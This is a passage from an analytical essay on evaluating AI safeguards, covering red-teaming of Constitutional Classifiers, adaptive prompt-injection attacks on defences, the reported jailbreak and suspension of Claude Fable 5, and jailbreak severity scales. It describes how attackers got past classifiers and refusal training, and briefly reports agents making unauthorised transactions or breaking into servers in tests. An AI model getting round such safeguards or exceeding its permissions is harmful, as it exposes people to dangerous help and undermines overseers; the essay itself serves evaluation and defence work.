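That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each combination, while the search ran only once on each. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two participants did worse than the search. A fairer conclusion is that one very good attacker and one automated run did about equally well, and that a crowd did better than either.

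The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to hijack. Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, and many were beginners, so the two figures probably reflect different people trying different things. A few defended challenges have a success rate of 0.0%, which is consistent with the claim that each challenge was beaten at least once only if those rates were rounded down from a few successes among many failures.

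In image recognition, algorithms that needed little compute had beaten defences much more reliably than people could. Automated attacks on language models were still slow and unreliable in 2025, so a developer who ran only automated tests could miss failures that a person would find. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human red-teamers and tell those testers which defences are in place.

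### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. They have the longest public record of any safeguard of this kind, and people tried to break them from the start.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first programme. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. It described the system's architecture to the participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed so that they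 could try again.

None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when the team required half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, but none answered more than five when it required the full detail. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but Anthropic tested that version with automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of human testing that Anthropic reported were spent on the prototype.

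A public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic reported that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons, with more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

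The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't use the monitoring that might catch a persistent attacker on its normal service.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had fully beaten the classifiers only once in about 3,700 hours of testing.

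Anthropic had meanwhile continued its own tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares successive designs by counting serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to its replacement, so the rate fell by about half. With counts this small, the drop could be due to chance. If the replacement had been as weak as the older design, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

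The time needed for a universal jailbreak also rose, from an average of 27 hours for the older design to 100 hours for its replacement, but the second figure is based on a single jailbreak. A third design, which needs less compute, had 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Luck is a less plausible explanation for that result, since it would produce one like it only about one time in 20, but Anthropic had also changed the questions and the payments by then. Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final production design produced no universal jailbreak.

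Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design either. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's null result accurately reported what its participants had found, but it did not rule out a universal jailbreak.

### What a null result bounds

A null result does carry information, and under simple assumptions it's easy to work out how much. Suppose that each hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, whatever happened in the other hours. If successes come at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty result would have had only a 5% chance:

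$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

With no success in 1,000 hours, roughly the effort Anthropic estimated for the Fable 5 bounty, the upper bound is about 3 successes per 1,000 hours. At that rate, another 300 hours would produce 0.9 successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be $1-e^{-0.9}$, or about 59%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 hours without a success can't rule out a better-than-even chance of at least one in the next 300.

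A long test that finds no successful attack is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Testers would have to work for 30,000 hours without a success to lower the bound to one success per 10,000 hours.

The same arithmetic makes the early history of Constitutional Classifiers less surprising. No success in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, nearly four successes would be expected in the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, and participants found one. The two results would be compatible even if the system and the questions had been identical.

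### Why real hours are neither independent nor alike

The formula treats each hour of red-teaming as an independent trial with fixed odds. This is wrong in several ways, most of which make the true bound looser than the formula's.

Attackers build on what they learn in earlier hours. In the public challenge, all the complete successes came on the last two days. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' own estimates. But the challenge's 3,700 hours, divided among 339 participants, come to about 11 hours each, so a typical participant may have stopped well before successes tend to come.

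Attackers also differ in experience. Anthropic's first programme included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and an hour of testing by a newcomer is not equivalent to an hour by an expert. The bound applies at best to more hours from the same mix of people, so the experts outside the bounty could succeed without contradicting it. Participants who have read the same published techniques will also tend to try the same things. If that overlap makes 1,000 hours worth only 200 independent ones, the upper bound rises from 3 per 1,000 hours to 15.

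Repeated attempts at the same attack can be far from independent. CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times on five malicious tasks, where the average success rate for a single attempt was 57%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have worked at least once. Counting repeated attempts raised the average only to 80%, because some tasks were much harder than others and repetition helped little on the hardest.

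Narisetty and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which faced an adaptive automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. An evaluator learns much less from a hundred tries at the same few targets than from a hundred independent tries, and the same is presumably true of a hundred hours spent attacking them.

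The number of hours is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in their programme spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They used usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, and they warn that those reports may have inflated the estimate. The familiar figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious reading of that interval. Depending on the true number of hours within it, the upper bound on the rate is between 0.4 and 0.9 per 1,000 hours, before any correction for overlap.

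The null result also depended heavily on the hardest few questions, because a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten. The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions as easy as the easiest one, someone might well have collected the full reward.

However, bounty participants who know the architecture and receive feedback on their answers should do better per hour than an outsider without these advantages. So the rate a bounty measures could be too high for ordinary misuse and too low for a skilled, well-funded group.

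### Whether a harder test is a fair one

A developer whose defence fails a re-test can object that the re-test was harder than anything the original paper claimed to pass. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) concede this about their own work. They attacked seven safeguards with methods adapted to nearly all of them, and describe the results as the outcome of this harder test, "not a correction of the original papers".

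If a paper's claim was only that a defence stops a named set of attacks, that claim still holds when a different attack succeeds. This argument gives less support to a developer who called a defence "robust" or sold it as protection against attackers in general, because customers will reasonably expect it to work against people who study it.

The objection is stronger when it is about resources. Nasr and colleagues put no firm limit on computing power, and a defence that takes a huge amount of it to beat may be good enough for most purposes. But their figures suggest that few of these defences took that much. Across all the models and defences in the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. Those medians leave out failed searches, so they understate how many queries the stronger combinations required, such as GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard.

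Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also show that one adaptive test isn't enough. Their strongest safeguard, a classifier that judges requests and answers, reduced one adaptive attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different kind of adaptive attacker, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier. A team that tested only the first attacker could have accurately reported 3% under adaptive attack and missed that the second succeeded about six times as often. All these percentages come from Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that Alotaibi and Ahmed chose because it resists harmful requests only weakly. The figures therefore don't carry over to current products, though success rates there probably also depend on the attacker.

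Even an adaptive evaluation can't show that a defense is secure. It can only break the defense or, as Nasr and colleagues put it, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Surviving an adaptive evaluation is still better evidence than surviving a fixed list of attacks, because the testers had a real chance of breaking the defense.

### Defences outside the model

All twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* depend on a model either recognising an attack or resisting it. Some developers of agents no longer rely on the model for this and instead put ordinary software between the agent and its tools, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get the action past the software. CaMeL, for example, fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted material. Progent checks each proposed action against explicit rules, such as which accounts the agent may send money to.

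Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The reason for leaving them out is sound, but several members of the team also helped develop CaMeL, so an independent adaptive test would be useful. CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it's meant to stop succeeded. They also found ways information could leak from it.

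Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three of AgentDojo's environments, and they repeated the experiment three times. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45% without it.

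An attacker who adapts can always fall back on the standard attack, so a competent one should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. The new attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, which means that it was weaker than the standard one, so its result is not comparable with the 90% and more that adaptive attackers achieved against most of the twelve earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tried only one design of attack and ran no automated search for better ones. One of the three environments also produced no successful attacks even without a defence, so it could not show whether the defence worked.

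The work comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this principle, and it has not been peer reviewed. LaunchSafe claims only that the result is consistent with software rules being a harder target. There is good reason to expect this, because clever phrasing doesn't loosen rules that ordinary software enforces. However, Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, and an attacker could try to manipulate that model.

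Even if these defences hold up against stronger attackers, they cover only actions. Software can block a bank transfer to an unknown account by checking the account number. Developers have no such check for whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon, so they still depend on models that recognise harmful text to stop jailbreaks that seek such information.

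## What counts as a failure, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Two testers can run the same attack on the same system and get the same answers but report different results, because they disagree about which answers count as failures. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after learning of a finding that Anthropic considered minor, and customers lost access to the model for 19 days.

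### Disagreements over the same output

Suppose a jailbreak gets harmful answers to eight of ten questions about cyberattacks. FAR.AI would call it universal, but Anthropic's first bounty programme would not have, because it required answers to all ten. Anthropic used looser wording in its June 2026 post on the return of Fable 5, which described a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of harmful behaviors". Eight questions out of ten might well qualify. FAR.AI's study requires success on at least 75% of a domain's requests, but its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives the threshold as more than three quarters. A jailbreak that works on exactly 15 of 20 requests would therefore meet only the study's threshold.

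The press release reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rohin Shah, a director of safety research at Google DeepMind, responded in WIRED that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He has a point, since a simple count treats a jailbreak that yields textbook material the same as one that yields expert help. But differences in severity don't explain why the same method found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

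Testers also disagree about whether to count answers that anyone could find elsewhere as failures. UK AISI and Anthropic's bounty programmes compare an answer with what a similar model would give without safeguards. Other evaluators compare it with what an attacker can already get from a search engine, a public tool or another AI system. Suppose a system should refuse to explain how a famous computer worm spread, but a jailbreak gets it to do so in about as much detail as an encyclopedia. The jailbreak worked completely by the first standard, but gave the attacker nothing by the second.

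Companies don't agree on what a jailbreak is. According to Business Standard, Microsoft applies the word to any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, and judges the consequences separately. Anthropic's definition is narrower. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under that definition, a developer could truthfully report no jailbreaks even if its model's refusals failed every day on requests that turned out to be harmless, whereas under Microsoft's it would have to count all of those failures.

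Even when testers agree on a standard, their judges may apply it inconsistently. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 disguised harmful requests to a small open model behind a classifier and recorded 62 refusals and a 48% attack success rate. That adds up to 110 outcomes, so if both figures come from the same run, as they appear to, at least ten responses were counted as both refusals and harmful answers. A response might, for example, open with a refusal and then help anyway. One automated judge checked for refusals and another for harm, although both used GPT-5 mini. When the team re-scored the answers with three other harm judges, every comparison kept its direction and statistical significance, but the rates still depended on the judge.

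### Which layer gets the credit for a refusal

When a developer puts a classifier in front of a model, either of them may refuse a harmful request. Published results usually give only the total, and readers tend to credit it to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues separated the two. Their classifier replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal message, so they could count its blocks by searching for that exact message. A judge then counted the model's own refusals among the remaining answers. If the classifier blocks $c$ requests and the model refuses $m$ of those that get through, the classifier's share of the refusals is

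$$\frac{c}{c+m}.$$

The main experiment used a text classifier called WildGuard, two small open models and two published methods of disguising requests. The team kept the classifier, models, requests and judge the same, and varied only what the classifier read. The table gives the results per 100 requests.

| What the classifier read | Blocked by the classifier | Refused by the model | Classifier's share |
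|---|---|---|---|
| A part of the input that did not contain the request | 0 | All observed refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The conditions in the first two rows can occur in deployment, but the one in the last row can't, because a real attacker sends only the disguised request. Only an evaluator, who has the original list of requests, can show the classifier the plain version.

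With no classifier, the disguised attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. The rate fell to between 25% and 48% when the classifier read what the attacker had sent, and to 1% when it read the plain request instead. Only the first of these tests was realistic, and in it the classifier lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, compared with 38 to 59 points in the second. A buyer who saw only the 1% figure would expect far more protection than the classifier provides.

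Even a correct count of blocks can overstate what a classifier adds. In one combination of model and disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but attack success fell by only 9 points, from 57% to 48%, presumably because many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. Zhang and colleagues say that they are dividing the refusals among the layers, not measuring the harm each layer prevents.

Whether the classifier or the model produces the refusals matters most when a customer puts the same classifier in front of a different model. The team first compared two classifiers on a model that refused most of the test requests by itself. With a classifier that read the whole input, the system refused all 100 requests, and the classifier accounted for 99 of those refusals. With one that read only part of the input, the system still refused 91, but the classifier accounted for none of them. On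 a second model, which answered many of the requests, the classifier with full coverage cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while two with partial coverage left it at 59% and 61%.

Adaptive attacks, the usual remedy for an inflated result, would not have exposed the error behind the 99% figure. An adaptive attacker would look for a better disguise, but the evaluation removes the disguise before the classifier reads the request. The classifier would still block nearly everything, and might look more impressive for having withstood a stronger attack. Finding the error requires checking what text the classifier received.

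This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other testing programs and found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the text the attacker sends, with no label to tell them apart. They found no published result that the mistake had inflated. The only clear case of inflation is their own test of ECSO, a defence that has the model check its answer and, if necessary, write a safer one. On one Gemini model, ECSO seemed to reduce attack success by 63 points when it could read the plain request. When it read the attacker's text instead, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

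They had predicted that the plain request would mainly help ECSO's harm check, but the effect came from the step that rewrites the answer. The model was answering the plain request rather than the disguised one, so the evaluation ran a different test from the one intended. Another defence, SemanticSmooth, rephrases the input, and it cut one attack's success rate from 57% to 2% whichever text its internal judge read. The error therefore depends on how a defence uses the text, and it doesn't affect some defences.

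A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly every request. Among the Gemini models in the study, the configuration with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

The team devised the analysis after collecting its first data, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is. It then registered its predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations. The main figures come from two small open models, so the percentages are weak evidence about large commercial systems. Testers of commercial systems with several layers of defense still have to determine which layer stopped an attack, and Anthropic's first public dispute over Fable 5 centered on that question.

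### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals. The classifiers run separately, so they stay on even when the refusals are bypassed.

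Anyone with the screenshots and some expertise could check whether the information was public. The claim that another model wrote some of the answers is harder to check without Anthropic's records. It is plausible, since Opus 4.8 answers requests that the classifiers block, but SecurityWeek's article doesn't identify which model wrote those answers.

The argument about layers is right that if the classifiers were still running, Pliny had not defeated the whole system. But refusal training is a safeguard too, and it failed, so this was a jailbreak by Microsoft's definition. The screenshots don't show whether the classifiers would have stopped a more dangerous request. Anthropic said a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the classifiers, but outsiders can't verify that.

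Pliny also published what were allegedly Fable 5's standing instructions. In its later draft on jailbreak severity, Anthropic excluded leaks of this kind as irrelevant to cyber risk and pointed out that it publishes such instructions itself.

On Friday, 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the controls came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

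This account of Amazon's report and the government's reasons comes from Anthropic's post. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* draws on the same post, so it doesn't independently confirm the account. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* attributes the suspension to Fable 5's reported cyber capabilities rather than to a particular jailbreak. The scope of the controls gives some support to that reading, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't obviously explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

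### Whether the Amazon finding was a failure

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos-class models and had involved only routine defensive work.

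If these results are right, they are strong evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic gave no success rates, numbers of attempts or prompts. It matters, for example, whether the weaker models had to search a whole program for the flaws or only examine a short passage that contained them, because confirming a flaw that someone else has found is much easier than finding it.

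The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found. The technique produced easy ones on the programs they tested, but it might have produced harder ones on others. To rule this out, a tester would have to try the technique on problems that only Mythos-class models can solve and see whether the safeguards still failed. Anthropic may have done this during the two weeks it worked on the report with the government and Amazon, but it did not describe such a test.

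Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, which it made larger than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may therefore get past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind. That claim presumably excludes some of the pre-launch tests, in which UK AISI got some multi-step cyber work past the safeguards.

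I find the argument about the margin persuasive. If testers count every wrongly permitted answer as a failure, a developer that blocks more will give them more chances to record one, so its reported failures could rise even as its system became safer.

It fits the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report better than the exploit code. In the list of cyber uses that Anthropic published after the model's return, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk, but developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block it. The list makes no exception for exploits that weaker models could also write, so the demonstration looks like a failure by Anthropic's own standard, even if it did no harm.

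Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was "minor" at most and that the government's response was outsized, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. The government may also have had reasons it didn't make public. Officials could not have known three days after launch how many similar techniques would follow, so they might have acted on what the jailbreak implied about the safeguards rather than on the harm it did.

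### The fix and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. According to The Decoder, users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

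Like any score on a known attack, the 99% is weak evidence of how the new classifier would handle a different technique. Users may also still get help when a request is blocked, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, its answer might be much the same. An evaluator would record a success for the safeguard if they scored Fable 5 alone, but might record no change if they scored everything the user receives.

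Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures or test conditions for CAISI's work. The description covers the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had already got past, so it can't mean that CAISI found them impossible to break.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

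### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic argued that the episode showed the need for a common scale, because developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and governments had no agreed threshold for stepping in. It proposed four criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, then published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

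Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what their existing tools allow. The highest score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could tell which. Breadth measures how many targets and tasks the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill with AI systems someone needs to turn a known technique into an attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

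The table applies the criteria to the Amazon finding. The scores are only an illustration and are not Anthropic's own.

| Criterion | Evidence | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do the same tasks | Zero |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit demonstration | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | Techzine described the technique as trivial, but nobody reported a working attack | Uncertain, possibly high |
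| Discoverability | Apparently confidential at first; the press had described it by the time Fable 5 returned | Low at first, then high |

A scorer would stop after the first row, because the draft rates any jailbreak with no capability gain as CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If the scorer thought that Fable 5 had found the flaws much faster or more reliably than the weaker models, capability gain might rise above zero, and the technique's apparent simplicity would then affect the rating. The result therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's comparison tests, which the company described only briefly.

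For jailbreaks that pass this first step, the draft adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Scorers cannot lower that level, but they can raise it if they think it understates the risk, for example when a narrow technique exposes a critical flaw in widely used software.

The level also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

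0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a bug-bounty programme, measures severity differently. It weights the share of AI companies affected at 25%, the share of models affected at 15%, how well the technique carries over to other subjects at 30%, and the quality of the output at 30%. A technique that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and gets 80% for quality would score 6.95 out of 10. The score does not account for whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

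A technique that works on every company's models therefore scores higher on 0DIN's scale, because it exposes a widespread weakness, but can score lower on Anthropic's, because an attacker could get the same help from several other models. 0DIN's method seems better for finding weaknesses that the whole industry shares, while Anthropic's is better for deciding whether one jailbreak is an emergency.

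### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The four scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

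The Forum gives its top score for scope to a technique that works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A technique that succeeded on a tenth of the requests in each of two categories might get that score but would fall far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

The Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A score of zero means that a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. The developer may still need to address it, but the Forum leaves that to ordinary platform policies and security ratings. A score of three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The two ends of the scale therefore use different comparisons. A fully jailbroken weak model may match its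 unprotected version and still give attackers nothing they don't already have. This case should probably score zero, because the Forum gives priority to the comparison with existing tools, but two scorers could easily disagree about cases in between.

The baseline moves as public models improve. The practical argument for this is that if criminals can already use a tool freely, blocking Fable 5 from doing the same work protects few people and hinders defenders. However, a moving baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model's jailbreaks help attackers only slightly more than the previous model's. Every jailbreak would get a low score, but attackers would end up with much more help than they had at the start.

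The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this problem in risk assessment generally and calls it "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it, but could hold back a careful developer while its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. The Forum considered the choice of baseline an open question.

A moving baseline also makes one company's score depend on its rivals' safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's comparison includes other models with weaker safeguards. A capable model that is easy to jailbreak could therefore lower the severity score of jailbreaks on every better-protected model, so companies that had spent heavily on safeguards would get milder ratings when those safeguards failed.

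The Forum is taking comments on the new framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company contributed to the framework.

### Developers as authors of the standard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that a handful of powerful developers write their own safety standards with almost no oversight. It proposes that government agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, as the government already does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would check that companies comply. Techzine similarly described Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook that the industry may have to follow.

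The Fable 5 episode lends this objection some support. In June, Anthropic argued in its defense that weaker models could do the same tasks. Its draft scale, published only days later, made that the deciding factor, so the incident scores zero on Anthropic's own evidence. The Forum's members could all benefit from a rule that excuses a jailbreak whenever another model can do the same thing. They also share an interest in avoiding sudden suspensions of their products.

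But an independent group would probably have chosen similar criteria, because anyone trying to prevent harm has to care about what attackers gain, how widely a technique works and how easy it is to use. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is one of the partners working on Anthropic's proposal. The rule that scorers may raise a provisional level but not lower it also works against developers. Neither scale stops a government from acting on a jailbreak that scores zero, and Anthropic itself has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

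I worry more about who scores jailbreaks than about which criteria they use. Developers have the logs and the unprotected versions of their models, and they often have the only full description of a jailbreak. When they also decide how much capability the jailbreak adds, outsiders can't easily challenge a score of zero. To test whether this biases the scores, developers and independent experts could score the same jailbreaks using the same evidence. If developers consistently scored jailbreaks of their own models lower than the experts did, outsiders would need to do the scoring.

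Such a test would require developers to let outsiders see and discuss jailbreaks, which they are more willing to do for some subjects than others. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid but unusually open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more closed. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to the severity of the risks. Outsiders who dispute Anthropic's score for a cyber jailbreak can therefore eventually publish their case, but may not be able to do so for a biological jailbreak.

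## How test conditions change what a model is seen to do

Jailbreaks involve an attacker, but agents can also do harm that nobody asked for, for example by breaking into a server because it holds the answer to their task. Testers look for this by giving a model a task, tools and a chance to misbehave, then counting how often it does.

The number of bad outcomes a test finds depends heavily on how testers set up the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in imitation email, sales and project-management software. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% when it had no special instructions about them, and 7.4% when OpenAI added a policy on when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default, so the lower figure is closer to what they would see. The policy made little difference to the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose overall rate of bad outcomes went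 from 3.4% to 3.0%.

No developer can try every combination of task, instructions, tools and safeguards, so an outsider who tests new scenarios will often find behaviour the developer did not report, even if the developer tested carefully and published everything.

### GPT-4.1 and instructions written for another model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. When CyberScoop asked why for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited policies that focus testing on severe harms and on models more powerful than the industry's best.

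SplxAI, a company that sells AI red-teaming, ran its own test of GPT-4.1 using a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules. It reused the instructions it had written for the older GPT-4o and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. It concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

SplxAI had written the test's instructions for GPT-4o, so the comparison with GPT-4.1 favoured GPT-4o. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions, but adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions didn't help, and in some cases raised the error rate. SplxAI got better results by rewriting the instructions from scratch, which took four to five hours and produced nearly 1,400 words. The original test was still realistic, since many businesses upgrade the model without changing anything else.

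The threefold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 1% to 3% matters much less than one from 20% to 60%. SplxAI also sells this kind of testing, so it had a commercial interest in the result. A few months later, Anthropic found both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o too willing to help with misuse, which supports the concern about GPT-4.1 but does not confirm that it was three times worse.

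### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company used the other's API, and both relaxed some external filters that would have interrupted the tests.

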